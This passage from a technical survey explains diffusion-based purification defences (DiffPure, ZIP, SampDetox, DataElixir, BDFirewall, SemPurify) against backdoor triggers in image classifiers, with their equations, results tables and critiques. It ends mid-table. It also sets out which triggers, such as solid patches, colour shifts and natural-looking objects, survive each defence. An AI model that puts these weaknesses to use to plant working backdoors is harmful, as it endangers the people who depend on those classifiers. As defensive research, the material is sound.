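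Sun and colleagues also tested a "Blended" attack, but its trigger was a faint patch of 15 × 15 random pixels in the lower right corner, less than 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image. Their results therefore do not contradict those of Shi and colleagues. Even this local version was difficult for BDMAE. On ten ImageNet classes, BDMAE with the larger autoencoder had a PA of 73.1% and an ASR of 14.3%, compared with 83.3% and 4.8% for weak ShrinkPad.

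Sun and colleagues acknowledge that BDMAE is designed for local triggers. For whole-image triggers, they suggest transforming the entire image before applying BDMAE, which would lose the advantage of leaving clean pixels unchanged.

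## Rebuilding the whole image with a diffusion model

BDMAE fails against whole-image triggers because it keeps most of the original pixels. A defender can instead redraw the image and replace every pixel, without needing to know whether there is a trigger, where it is or how large it is.

Shi and colleagues argued for this approach in 2023, when they proposed ZIP (Zero-shot Image Purification). Most of a triggered image is ordinary content, such as a face, a car or a building, and a generator trained on many photographs has learned how these look. A trigger such as a mosaic patch or a layer of coloured noise probably appears nowhere in its training data. If the generator produces only images like those it learned from, it should redraw the car without the mosaic. The defender can use a public generator unmodified, without sample images or access to the classifier's weights.

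This reasoning applies only to artificial patterns. A generator has been trained on many photographs of people in sunglasses, so it is unlikely to remove a pair that serves as a physical trigger.

The new picture must also show the same car as the old one, so the defender must give the generator enough of the input to reproduce the content but too little to reproduce the trigger. DiffPure (2022) supplies a noisy copy of the input, while ZIP supplies a blurred one.

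### How a diffusion model draws

A diffusion model learns to draw by learning to remove noise. Its forward process adds random noise to a photograph in many small steps, often 1,000. One formula gives the result after t steps:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ·x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε

Here x₀ is the photograph, with pixel values from −1 to 1, and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Step i adds noise with variance βᵢ, and ᾱₜ is the product of the values αᵢ = 1 − βᵢ over the first t steps. As t increases, ᾱₜ falls from near 1 to almost 0. When ᾱₜ is 0.9, the photograph keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32; when ᾱₜ is 0.1, these figures are 32% and 0.95.

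A neural network g learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and the step number, so εₜ = g(xₜ, t). Solving the first formula for x₀ then gives an estimate of the clean photograph:

x₀|ₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ)·εₜ) / √ᾱₜ

This estimate is vague when the noise is heavy. The reverse process therefore removes only a little noise at a time and makes a new prediction at every step:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ)·[xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)·εₜ] + σₜ·ε

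The last term adds a small amount of fresh noise, which shrinks to zero at the final step. Starting from pure noise, the process produces a new picture that resembles the training photographs.

### DiffPure: adding noise part of the way

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure as a defence against adversarial examples, not backdoors. It runs the forward process only up to a time t*, between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise), then runs the reverse process back to 0. The noise should hide the attacker's small changes but leave the main shapes visible, so that the model can restore the image from those shapes.

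Nie and colleagues supported this idea by proving that clean and attacked images become steadily harder to tell apart as noise is added. More precisely, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a measure of how much they differ, never increases during the forward process. The theorem holds for any kind of change, including a backdoor trigger, but it does not establish how much noise is enough.

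They also derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. It equals the size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with t*. This limit is lowest when no noise is added, so it limits the damage purification can do but doesn't show that purification removes the attack.

The same noise also erases image content. In their CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* rose, while accuracy on attacked images first rose and then fell. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) likewise says that a short forward process may leave some of the perturbation, while a long one loses the content.

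DiffPure worked well against the attacks it was built for. With t* = 0.1, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly recognised 89.0% of clean images and 70.6% of images altered by an attacker who knew the defence. The best earlier method that used no extra training data reached 65.2% on altered images. Part of the protection came from randomness in the reverse process, since a deterministic version lowered accuracy on altered images to 39.9%.

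Patch triggers are harder to remove because they change pixels much more. The attacks in that test changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, or 0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1. When ᾱₜ is 0.9, the noise is about five times as strong as that. But a white square differs from a mid-grey background by 1.0, which is three times as strong as the noise. The square stays plainly visible, and the model is likely to redraw it as part of the content. Making the noise five times as strong as the square would require an ᾱₜ of about 0.04, which would also remove most of the picture.

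### DiffPure against backdoors

Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure against patch triggers in 2023, using only 500 images because the method is slow. On CIFAR-10, it reduced ASR from 99.0% to 16.2% or 15.6%, depending on how they ran the reverse process. BDMAE's ASR in the same test was at most 0.9%.

Their explanation is that DiffPure was designed for imperceptible changes and does not easily remove a visible trigger completely. In their sample images, the trigger often remained, although it sometimes no longer worked. DiffPure also altered the content, changing people's expressions and facial features and sometimes failing to restore the digits on traffic signs. The problem was worse for small images. The diffusion model worked at 256 × 256 pixels, so each CIFAR-10 picture had to be enlarged eightfold in both directions for purification and then shrunk again.

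On Imagenette, whose images are already that size, Shi and colleagues found that DiffPure reduced the ASR of a 9 × 9 BadNets patch only from 94.5% to 91.4%. For a random pattern blended over the whole image at 20% opacity, it reduced ASR from 99.9% to 43.8%. The difference fits the arithmetic, since the noise hides a faint pattern more easily than a solid patch.

*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) attributes the weakness to starting from a partly noised image, which still carries the corrupted structure. The reverse process can get stuck near that structure. The paper proposes starting from pure noise and using the attacked image only as a guide. The guidance must be strong enough to recover the content but not so strong that the result resembles the attacked image. ZIP applies this idea to backdoors, using a blurred copy of the input as the guide.

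### How ZIP splits an image

Let A be the operation that replaces each block of 2 × 2 pixels with its average, and let A† copy each average back into all four positions. A†Ax is then a blocky, blurred version of the image x at its original size. Averaging the blurred version again gives the same averages, so AA†A = A. Adding and subtracting A†Ax splits the image into two parts:

x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

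I is the operation that changes nothing. The first part is what the blur keeps, and the second is the detail it removes. For a block with the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the first part is 0.5 in all four positions, and the second is −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The second part always averages to zero within a block, so none of it appears in the blurred copy.

The defender receives x + p, where p is the change the trigger makes, and computes x_A = A(x + p). It follows that Ax = x_A − Ap. Substituting this into the split gives the image that the defender wants to recover:

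x = A†x_A − A†Ap + (I − A†A)x

The defender knows the first term. The second is the unknown trigger after averaging, and the third is the lost detail, which the diffusion model has to supply.

### The guided reverse step

At each step of the reverse process, the diffusion model offers an estimate x₀|ₜ of the finished picture. ZIP keeps the fine detail of this estimate but replaces its blurred part with the one from the input. Adding the predicted noise back, so that the image is again at noise level t, gives:

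x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ·A†x_A − √ᾱₜ·A†Ap + (I − A†A)xₜ + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·A†Aεₜ

The defender does not know p, so ZIP drops the second term:

x̂ₜ = √ᾱₜ·A†x_A + (I − A†A)xₜ + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·A†Aεₜ

Shi and colleagues justify this by arguing that √ᾱₜ is tiny when the reverse process begins, that attackers usually keep triggers faint, and that averaging removes a trigger's high frequencies. These reasons do not always hold. √ᾱₜ approaches 1 as the reverse process nears its end, a trigger such as a solid white square is not faint, and a smooth pattern has few high frequencies to remove.

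They address the first of these problems with a confidence weight, λ, which relaxes the guidance as the picture takes shape:

x̃ₜ = (1 − ᾱₜ^λ)·x̂ₜ + ᾱₜ^λ·xₜ

With λ = 0, the model generates the image without guidance. With a very large λ, the guidance stays at full strength almost to the end. Between these extremes, the guided version dominates early, when ᾱₜ is small, and loses influence later. At ᾱₜ = 0.5, its weight is 75% if λ is 2 and 99.9% if λ is 10. At ᾱₜ = 0.9, the weights fall to 19% and 65%. A low λ therefore lets the model redraw the blurred part of the image more freely, including whatever remains of the trigger.

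ZIP can also combine several transformations by computing x̂ₜ for each and taking the average. The second transformation in the experiments is conversion to greyscale, where A averages the red, green and blue values of each pixel and A† copies the result into all three. Greyscale removes colour but keeps fine detail, whereas blur does the opposite. A drawback of averaging the two is that a black-and-white chessboard pattern, which blur would erase, passes through greyscale unchanged and so re-enters every guided step at half weight.

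The complete algorithm is:

1. Blur the incoming image, and make a greyscale copy if the defence uses one.
2. Start from pure random noise.
3. Predict the noise in the current image with the diffusion model.
4. Compute x̂ₜ for each transformation and average the results.
5. Mix this average with xₜ according to λ.
6. Take an ordinary reverse step from the mixture.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until no noise is left, and send the finished picture to the classifier.

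Shi and colleagues used a public diffusion model from OpenAI and a faster form of the reverse process that needs only 20 steps.

### What remains of the trigger

For the version without the confidence weight, Shi and colleagues prove that the output is:

x̂₀ = x + A†Ap + δ′, where Aδ′ = 0

So the output contains the clean image, the transformed trigger and an error that consists only of fine detail. The transformed trigger is there almost directly because of ZIP's design, which takes the blurred part of the picture from the input. Blurring the output therefore gives the same result as blurring the triggered image, and any part of the trigger that survives averaging remains in the output.

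How much survives depends on the pattern inside each 2 × 2 block:

| Trigger in the block | Change in the average | What remains in the output |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel raised by 0.8 | 0.2 | Four pixels raised by 0.2 |
| Two diagonal pixels raised by 0.8, the other two lowered by 0.8 | 0 | Nothing |
| All four pixels raised by 0.8 | 0.8 | All four pixels raised by 0.8 |

The single bright pixel becomes a wider, fainter square, which the classifier may no longer recognise as the trigger. The uniform patch passes through unchanged. If this patch were shifted one pixel across and one down, it would cover a quarter of each of four blocks and become a 4 × 4 square raised by only 0.2. Position matters less for a larger patch. A plain 6 × 6 patch always fills at least four whole blocks, which is consistent with ZIP's failure against patches of that size in later tests.

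A uniform colour shift, like the trigger designed by Jiang and colleagues, also survives in full, because A†Ap then equals p. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure cannot defend against colour changes either.

### Doubts about the error bound

Dropping the trigger term introduces an error at every step, and such errors could build up. Shi and colleagues give a bound to rule this out:

‖δₜ‖ ≤ [(1 − ᾱₜ)·√αₜ₊₁ / √(1 − ᾱₜ₊₁)]·‖A‖·‖ε′ₜ₊₁‖

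Here δₜ is the blurred part of the error at step t, and ε′ₜ₊₁ is the change that the leftover trigger causes in the model's noise prediction at the step before. The bound is useful only if ε′ is small.

The supporting lemma assumes that the noise predictions are Gaussian. Nothing ensures this, because a network's prediction is a fixed function of its input and depends on what the image shows. The proof then adds the variances of the predictions with and without the trigger, which is valid only if the two are independent. The two predictions come from the same network and nearly the same image, so they should be strongly correlated. If the variances did add, ε′ would vary more than the noise prediction itself, which contradicts the claim that ε′ is much smaller.

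That claim assumes instead that the trigger is subtle, and so foreign to the diffusion model that it causes little response. But a bright patch is not subtle, and an unfamiliar pattern could just as well make the predictions erratic, because a network's behaviour is least certain on inputs unlike its training data.

The bound also covers only the blurred part of the error. It does not limit errors in fine detail, where the model could redraw part of a trigger or change a digit on a traffic sign. The proof omits the confidence weight used in the experiments. The evidence that ZIP works is therefore experimental.

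### ZIP's results

Shi and colleagues tested three attacks on three datasets, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The BadNets patch was 2 × 2 pixels on the small images and 9 × 9 on Imagenette. PhysicalBA used patches of the same sizes but varied their position and appearance. The blended trigger was a random pattern mixed in at 20%.

Each cell in this table of the 2023 results gives CA, PA and ASR in per cent. "Blur" means the classifier receives the blurred image A†x_A without restoration.

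| Dataset and attack | No defence | ShrinkPad | Blur | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 82.3 / 10.0 / 100 | 62.9 / 63.1 / 9.3 | 58.2 / 53.5 / 21.8 | 79.0 / 79.1 / 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 80.3 / 10.0 / 100 | 59.0 / 40.2 / 2.3 | 55.9 / 49.9 / 3.0 | 72.6 / 58.0 / 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, PhysicalBA | 85.3 / 11.2 / 98.7 | 82.8 / 18.4 / 90.5 | 41.8 / 41.4 / 1.1 | 80.1 / 80.3 / 4.3 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 96.5 / 5.7 / 100 | 78.3 / 78.8 / 5.8 | 96.0 / 95.1 / 7.3 | 96.2 / 96.0 / 6.2 |
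| GTSRB, Blended | 96.6 / 5.8 / 99.9 | 76.8 / 56.4 / 10.5 | 93.7 / 73.9 / 11.1 | 95.7 / 81.3 / 8.5 |
| GTSRB, PhysicalBA | 96.8 / 5.7 / 100 | 97.4 / 5.7 / 100 | 91.0 / 90.5 / 5.5 | 95.4 / 94.9 / 6.6 |
| Imagenette, BadNets | 85.0 / 15.0 / 94.5 | 71.2 / 70.7 / 8.6 | 81.5 / 79.9 / 16.5 | 84.1 / 84.0 / 7.6 |
| Imagenette, Blended | 86.1 / 10.2 / 99.9 | 74.1 / 36.1 / 20.6 | 79.0 / 25.6 / 79.4 | 81.4 / 78.4 / 8.4 |
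| Imagenette, PhysicalBA | 90.7 / 34.3 / 72.9 | 90.2 / 13.1 / 96.8 | 84.8 / 74.9 / 32.4 | 87.3 / 86.5 / 10.9 |

ZIP had the highest PA in all nine tests. Its lead was largest on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, where it averaged 72.5% and 83.0%, compared with 48.3% and 60.1% for blur and about 40% on both datasets for ShrinkPad. ShrinkPad barely worked against PhysicalBA, which attackers train to withstand such transformations, and on Imagenette it raised ASR.

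The remaining ASR overstates how often attacks succeed, because it evidently counts images that really belong to the target class. These make up about 5.7% of the images on GTSRB and 10% on the other two datasets, so an ASR of about 6% after purification may include hardly any successful attacks.

The gap between CA and PA was less than one point on every dataset for the two patch attacks, but about 15 points on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB for the blended trigger. The purified images evidently still contained enough of the blended pattern to cause errors, even though the classifier seldom returned the attacker's label.

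Comparing ZIP with its first stage alone, the blur, shows how much the diffusion model contributed. For BadNets on GTSRB, blurring alone gave a PA of 95.1%, and restoration added less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, restoration raised PA for the same attack by more than 25 points, mainly by repairing damage from the blur. For the blended trigger on Imagenette, the blurred images still had an ASR of 79.4%, so the diffusion model must have disabled most of the triggers itself.

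### Why loose guidance matters

The formula for ZIP's output does not predict that last result, since the blurred and restored images should contain the same A†Ap. Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests an explanation. They compared ZIP with DDNM, which restores damaged photographs using the same split of the image but keeps the blurred part fixed to the end, much as ZIP would with a very large λ. They also tried blurring images before running DiffPure. Each cell gives CA, PA and ASR on Imagenette, in per cent.

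| Defence | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 78.9 / 18.1 / 91.4 | 80.6 / 56.7 / 43.8 |
| Blur, then DiffPure | 75.1 / 74.3 / 10.2 | 75.9 / 74.0 / 13.5 |
| Blur, then DDNM | 84.6 / 82.2 / 9.1 | 85.4 / 15.5 / 93.4 |
| ZIP | 84.1 / 84.0 / 7.6 | 81.4 / 78.4 / 8.4 |

DDNM had the best CA but restored the blended trigger along with the picture. ZIP's CA was four points lower on that attack, but it removed most of the trigger's effect, probably because its confidence weight let the diffusion model redraw the coarse pattern in the later steps instead of preserving it. Blurring before DiffPure also worked fairly well, but CA was lower because DiffPure's reverse process has no guide for recovering the lost detail.

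This makes the choice of λ critical, and Shi and colleagues chose it separately for each kind of attack, using 2 for the blended trigger and 10 for the two patch attacks. On Imagenette, they also used a weaker blur for BadNets than for the other attacks. A defender with no prior knowledge of the attack could not have picked these settings, although they describe ZIP as needing no such knowledge. Running all nine tests with one value of λ and one blur size would show how much of ZIP's advantage remains without tuning for each attack.

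Shi and colleagues warn that ZIP may also do worse on highly specialised images, which its diffusion model may not generate well. They suggest switching to a more suitable model or fine-tuning the existing one on a small collection of such images. Yu and colleagues object that ZIP can still alter fine visual details, a risk that applies to every clean image as well. TRIM limits this risk by repainting only suspicious regions. For the repainting, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion for high-resolution images and a simpler filling method for small ones.

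## Diffusion purification with selective noise, detection or semantic guidance

DiffPure and ZIP treat all images, and all pixels within them, the same way. This is wasteful when an image carries no trigger or only a small patch. It also forces the defender to choose one setting for all triggers, although a solid patch needs much stronger noise than a faint pattern. A more selective purifier could redraw only the suspicious images or regions. It could also redraw everything but guide the generator with information about what the picture should show.

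SampDetox and BDFirewall vary the purification by region and by kind of trigger. DataElixir selects which images need purification, and SemPurify gives the generator a description of the image's content.

### SampDetox: light noise first, then strong noise where needed

In *SampDetox* (2024), Yang, Jia and colleagues tested whether triggers that are hard to see are also easy to destroy. They applied ten attacks to CIFAR-10, with 200 images per attack, and measured the trigger's visibility and robustness in each image. Visibility is v = (1 − SSIM)/2, where SSIM is the structural similarity between the triggered image and the clean one. Robustness is the smallest proportion of noise, η, that changes the classifier's label when the triggered image x is mixed with random noise ε to give (1 − η)·x + η·ε.

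Triggers with a visibility below 0.13 generally failed before η reached 0.18, and those that withstood more noise were easy to see. One image with WaNet's warp had a visibility of 0.005 and a robustness of 0.072, while one with SIG's stripes had a visibility of 0.197 and a robustness of 0.432. If this pattern holds, a defender needs strong noise only against triggers that are easy to find.

SampDetox uses a diffusion model with 1,000 noise steps and never queries the classifier:

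1. Add 20 steps of noise to the whole image and let the model remove it.
2. Compute the SSIM between the input and the restored image around each pixel.
3. Add up to 120 steps of noise to the restored image, with the most noise where the two images differ most.
4. Run the reverse process from step 120, leaving each pixel alone until the process reaches that pixel's own noise level.

The published pseudocode multiplies 120 by the similarity itself, which would add the most noise where the image changed least. The accompanying description makes clear that the researchers intended the opposite.

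This table shows CIFAR-10 results after the first, global stage (step 1) and after the complete procedure. Each cell in the last two columns gives PA, then ASR, in per cent.

| Attack | Average visibility | Global stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.005 | 88.9 / 5.6 | 88.9 / 5.6 |
| BadNets | 0.052 | 88.2 / 6.6 | 90.2 / 2.1 |
| Blended | 0.067 | 86.7 / 1.9 | 86.7 / 2.0 |
| Label-consistent | 0.121 | 61.5 / 34.8 | 74.4 / 1.6 |
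| TrojanNN (picture of an apple) | 0.137 | 35.5 / 46.9 | 90.0 / 1.9 |
| SIG | 0.185 | 9.5 / 92.3 | 65.1 / 11.0 |

Light noise was enough for the faint triggers, and the local stage mattered most for the visible ones. Averaged over all ten attacks, SampDetox had a CA of 88.6%, a PA of 84.2% and an ASR of 3.6%, compared with 86.3%, 76.8% and 8.8% for ZIP.

The two settings have to be balanced. With five steps of global noise, the average ASR of the faint triggers was 27.6%. With 40 steps it was 1.7%, no better than with 20, and CA had fallen from 90.7% to 82.3%.

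Even the "strong" noise is modest. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise schedule that Yang and colleagues used gives a standard deviation of about 0.04 after 20 steps and about 0.20 after 120. The black and white pixels of their BadNets pattern differ by 2.0, so the pattern remains visible under the noise, and removing it depends on the diffusion model treating it as an anomaly.

Yang and colleagues present a theorem that trigger regions change more than clean ones during restoration. Its proof assumes that the model predicts noise less accurately over a trigger, since the model's training data contained no triggers. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. But the model may predict noise more accurately over an unfamiliar plain white square than over familiar grass, whose fine detail is hard to infer.

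The diffusion model's training data also affects CA. On celebrity photographs with a BadNets trigger, a model trained on faces gave a CA of 92.1%, while one trained on ImageNet gave 55.5%. Fine-tuning the ImageNet model on faces raised this to 88.6%. All three models kept ASR below 2%, so a defender who measured only ASR would have missed the differences in CA.

### DataElixir: watching whether the label changes

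Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DATAELIXIR*, aimed to clean a training set before training the final classifier. They expected repeated redrawing to remove a trigger while preserving the content, so a classifier should at some point recognise a poisoned bird labelled "airplane" as a bird. A clean bird should keep its label throughout.

The method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted dataset, including any poisoned images.
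2. Add 150 steps of noise to each training image and remove it again, for five rounds. Keep the last ten images from each round, which makes 50 in total.
3. Let the classifier label all 50. If the second most common label appears at least five times, the image is suspicious. If the labels agree with each other but not with the dataset's label, the image counts as poisoned.
4. Group the suspicious and poisoned images by their label in the dataset, and look for a label with unusually many of them or with an unusual mixture of new labels. This is the attacker's target.
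5. For flagged images with that label, substitute a redrawn version and correct the label, using a new classifier trained on the cleaned data where the correct label is uncertain.

Step 4 avoids much of the false-alarm problem that affects Lite-BD. If noise makes the classifier label a clean photograph of a deer as a horse, and "deer" is not the target label, DataElixir keeps the original photograph and its label. It can do this because it processes the whole dataset, in which poisoned images from many classes share one wrong label.

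Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, DataElixir detected an average of 97.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the clean ones. The resulting classifiers averaged 93.4% accuracy and 1.5% ASR. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the averages over seven attacks were 65.7% and 0.8%. The best of four earlier methods for cleaning datasets left an average ASR of 12.2% on CIFAR-10 and 9.2% on Tiny ImageNet. DataElixir's accuracies are not comparable with CA elsewhere, because its classifiers were retrained and then tested on unaltered images.

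A mismatched diffusion model harmed this method less than it harmed SampDetox. When Zhou and colleagues cleaned CIFAR-10 with a model trained on celebrity faces, accuracy was still between 89.3% and 91.3%. Most clean images stay in the dataset unaltered, so poor redrawing affects few of them.

DataElixir loses much of this protection when a defender uses it on incoming images instead. A new image has no dataset label to compare with, and the defender cannot tell from a single image which label the attacker is targeting. If the classifier in use belongs to someone else, the defender also cannot train a new one to settle uncertain cases.

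### BDFirewall: a different tool for each kind of trigger

SampDetox measures visibility over the whole picture, so a small black-and-white patch scores low even though it is easy to see. In *BDFirewall*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that this leads SampDetox to apply too little noise to such patches. They instead classify triggers by how much each one changes the area it covers. A high-visibility trigger replaces pixels, a semi-visible one mixes a pattern into the whole image, and a low-visibility one makes almost imperceptible changes. BDFirewall has a tier for each type and runs all three on every image, without querying the classifier.

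The defender needs a small set of clean images that resemble the classifier's data. Yu and colleagues say the defender uses these images to calibrate detection thresholds, but Li and colleagues say the images are for training the networks in the first two tiers.

Tier 1 finds and fills patches. Its first network learns from clean images onto which the defender pastes random triangles, squares and circles filled with noise, mosaics or plain colours. It produces a mask m that is 1 on clean pixels and 0 on the patch. A second network fills the gap:

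x₁ = m·x + (1 − m)·R(x, m)

Here R is the second network's reconstruction. A patch covers so few pixels that the first network could score well by calling everything clean. Li and colleagues add a Dice loss to counter this:

L = 1 − 2·Σmy / (Σm + Σy)

In this formula, m is the true mask, y is the predicted one and the sums run over all pixels. The loss measures overlap between the clean areas, which are large. If nine of 1,024 pixels belong to the trigger and the network misses them all, the loss is only 0.004. It would be 1 if the formula measured overlap between the trigger areas instead. The network's good results on patches must therefore come mainly from the other part of its training loss, which scores each pixel separately.

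Tier 2 uses a network that treats the clean content of an image as noise and removes it, which leaves the trigger. The network learns to remove clean content because clean images have more in common with each other than unknown triggers do. For training, the defender blends an artificial pattern Δ into a clean image x with a random weight w between 0.1 and 0.4. The network is trained to recover the pattern from the mixture and to return a blank image when there is no pattern. The tier then subtracts the network's output from the image.

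Taken literally, this subtraction removes too much. The mixture is (1 − w)·x + w·Δ, so subtracting Δ at full strength gives (1 − w)·(x − Δ), in which the trigger reappears as a negative. The outputs that Li and colleagues publish are so faint that they magnified them threefold for display, which suggests that the network presumably predicts the pattern at roughly its strength in the image.

Tier 3 adds 20 steps of noise and removes it with a diffusion model, like the global stage of SampDetox.

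The next table shows what each tier contributed on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives PA, then ASR, in per cent.

| Tiers in use | BadNets | Blended | SIG | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 / 95.0 | 0.1 / 99.9 | 0.7 / 99.3 | 9.8 / 89.7 |
| Tier 1 | 90.7 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 99.4 | 0.1 / 99.9 | 9.8 / 89.7 |
| Tier 2 | 5.1 / 94.9 | 70.2 / 26.1 | 71.8 / 14.9 | 35.9 / 59.7 |
| Tier 3 | 5.0 / 95.0 | 39.4 / 53.1 | 1.0 / 98.9 | 84.5 / 1.4 |
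| All three | 84.7 / 2.4 | 74.7 / 4.0 | 74.7 / 2.0 | 84.4 / 2.8 |

The tiers have clearly distinct roles, but the two that were unnecessary for BadNets lowered its PA by six points. Their order also matters, because diffusion smooths the sharp edges that reveal a patch. Running tier 3 first raised the ASR of BadNets to 25–28%.

Averaged over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, BDFirewall lowered CA from 92.0% without a defence to 87.7%, with a PA of 82.4% and an ASR of 2.5%. Over nine attacks on CIFAR-100, it lowered CA from 66.5% to 58.2%, with a PA of 50.8%. On Imagenette, CA averaged 84.8% and PA averaged 78.4%.

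BDFirewall processed 128 images in 0.81 seconds, compared with 80.5 seconds for ZIP. That makes it about 99 times as fast, although Li and colleagues report 111 times.

The artificial triggers used in training may resemble the real ones in these tests, since mosaics look much like a BadNets grid. But the networks also worked against a picture of an apple and a Hello Kitty cartoon, neither of which is a simple shape. Tier 2 has to model clean content before it can subtract it. When Li and colleagues trained the networks on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, average CA and PA on CIFAR-10 each fell by about five points. ASR rose by only 1.1 points on average, but for SIG it rose from 2.0% to 8.4%.

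### SemPurify: telling the generator what the picture shows

SemPurify, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2026, blurs and redraws every image, much as ZIP does. The difference is that its generator also receives information about the content from before the blur:

1. An image-tagging network, the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), examines the original input. It produces an embedding, which is a list of numbers describing visual features, and a set of tags such as "clock", "church" and "cloudy".
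2. SemPurify blurs the input to damage any trigger.
3. Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from text, redraws the image from noise. The tags serve as its text prompt, and extra layers feed in the embedding. ControlNet, an add-on that makes the output follow a given layout, supplies the structure of the blurred image.

Yu and colleagues used an existing checkpoint trained for image restoration without adapting it to their datasets, so the defender needs neither clean images nor access to the classifier.

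They tested five attacks on each dataset. This table gives average CA, PA and ASR, in per cent, with DataElixir applied only to incoming images.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 / 10.1 / 99.9 | 98.1 / 5.9 / 99.8 | 86.2 / 18.8 / 89.9 |
| BDMAE | 88.3 / 45.9 / 40.3 | 97.3 / 65.7 / 26.2 | 80.7 / 44.8 / 35.7 |
| ZIP | 75.7 / 71.7 / 2.7 | 81.3 / 75.3 / 6.8 | 81.3 / 78.8 / 6.6 |
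| DataElixir | 88.6 / 68.9 / 1.3 | 94.8 / 34.3 / 13.6 | 86.3 / 55.7 / 34.4 |
| SemPurify | 86.3 / 85.0 / 1.2 | 90.8 / 85.8 / 2.4 | 83.7 / 82.6 / 3.2 |

SemPurify had the highest PA of the methods compared, including SampDetox, on all three datasets. Its CA fell most on GTSRB, by more than seven points. This may be partly because a tag such as "traffic sign" gives the generator no information about whether the speed limit is 30 or 80.

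The ASR without a defence includes images whose true class is the target class. On CIFAR-10, the rows with a defence appear to leave these images out, because an ASR of 1% with a PA of 85% would hardly be possible otherwise.

Yu and colleagues ran SemPurify on Imagenette with only the embedding, with only the tags and with both, to separate the effects of the two kinds of guidance. The "Semantic Blended" attack blends a cartoon into the image. Each cell gives CA, PA and ASR in per cent.

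| Attack | Embedding only | Tags only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 83.2 / 83.4 / 1.1 | 68.8 / 69.2 / 0.2 | 83.2 / 83.2 / 1.0 |
| Blended | 84.0 / 82.0 / 0.3 | 70.9 / 70.8 / 0.0 | 84.4 / 82.6 / 0.3 |
| Semantic Blended | 73.4 / 72.6 / 7.0 | 56.8 / 60.2 / 0.3 | 79.4 / 77.7 / 6.1 |
| WaNet | 82.4 / 82.7 / 1.8 | 65.8 / 65.4 / 0.4 | 76.9 / 76.9 / 1.6 |

The embedding accounts for most of the PA. Adding tags to it changed PA by less than one point for BadNets and Blended, and raised it by five points for Semantic Blended. For WaNet, adding tags apparently lowered PA by almost six points, but this result is doubtful because the same full method had a PA of 82.3% in the main experiment.

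Tags alone gave the lowest ASR in every row. They can carry very little of a trigger, but they also carry little information about the image. The embedding preserves more of the trigger and more of the image. Yu and colleagues did not test a version with neither kind of guidance, so it is unclear how much of SemPurify's lead over ZIP comes from semantic guidance and how much from a stronger image generator.

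### When the detector misses a trigger

A defence that skips images it considers clean does not protect against triggered images that it mistakes for clean ones. Against the blended noise pattern on Imagenette, DataElixir had a CA of 86.2%, the same as without a defence, but ASR was 96.7% and PA was 3.1%. High CA makes selective purification attractive, but here it did not show that the defence worked.

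Yu and colleagues attribute DataElixir's weak results to triggered images that escape detection, but on GTSRB the redrawing must also have damaged many images. Average ASR there was only 13.6% and PA was 34.3%, so roughly half the triggered signs received a label that was neither the attacker's nor the true one.

Later stages do not necessarily catch what an earlier one misses. With tier 1 of BDFirewall switched off, the other two tiers left the ASR of BadNets at 93.0%. SampDetox also depends on its first stage, because it finds a trigger only if the diffusion model has already altered it after light noise. If the model restores a patch faithfully, the images before and after this step match, and the patch receives little further noise. Li and colleagues examined SampDetox's location maps and found that most either missed the trigger or marked something when there was no local trigger.

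TRIM, the defence by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, confirms suspicious regions one at a time by checking whether removing each one changes the classifier's label. This can fail when an image contains two triggers and either is enough to activate the backdoor, since removing one leaves the label unchanged. In their test with two triggers, ASR was still only 3.5%, but it was 16.3% for input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image. TRIM also ignores any region larger than a quarter of the image, to avoid repainting the main subject, so a trigger that fills the image could escape.

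### When the trigger looks like content

All four designs rely on a generator or detector to tell the trigger from the image's real content. In Li and colleagues' tests, BDFirewall failed against a backdoor triggered by green cars, because green paint is a normal part of a car photograph. SampDetox only partly stopped an attack that joins two natural images, reducing ASR from 90.2% to 37.3%, with a PA of 38.5%. It removed reflection triggers, which also look natural, with an ASR of 1.7% on CIFAR-10, because light noise is enough to disable them.

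SemPurify has a more specific weakness, because it extracts its tags and embedding before the blur, while the trigger is still intact. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, the tagger may well output "sunglasses", which would prompt the generator to draw them. Yu and colleagues give one reassuring example, in which a BadNets patch on a photograph of a church makes the classifier predict a dog. The patch added the tags "daylight" and "lead to" but nothing about dogs. However, a meaningless patch is an easy case, and the main danger is that the generator brings back the trigger, which it could do without any tag mentioning a dog.

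The Semantic Blended attack is a harder test. It mixes in a Hello Kitty picture on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and a blue elephant on Imagenette, at 10% opacity. The ordinary Blended attack uses random noise at 20%. SemPurify's results were as follows, with CA, PA and ASR in per cent:

| Dataset | Blended | Semantic Blended |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5 / 82.8 / 1.2 | 84.4 / 83.2 / 2.4 |
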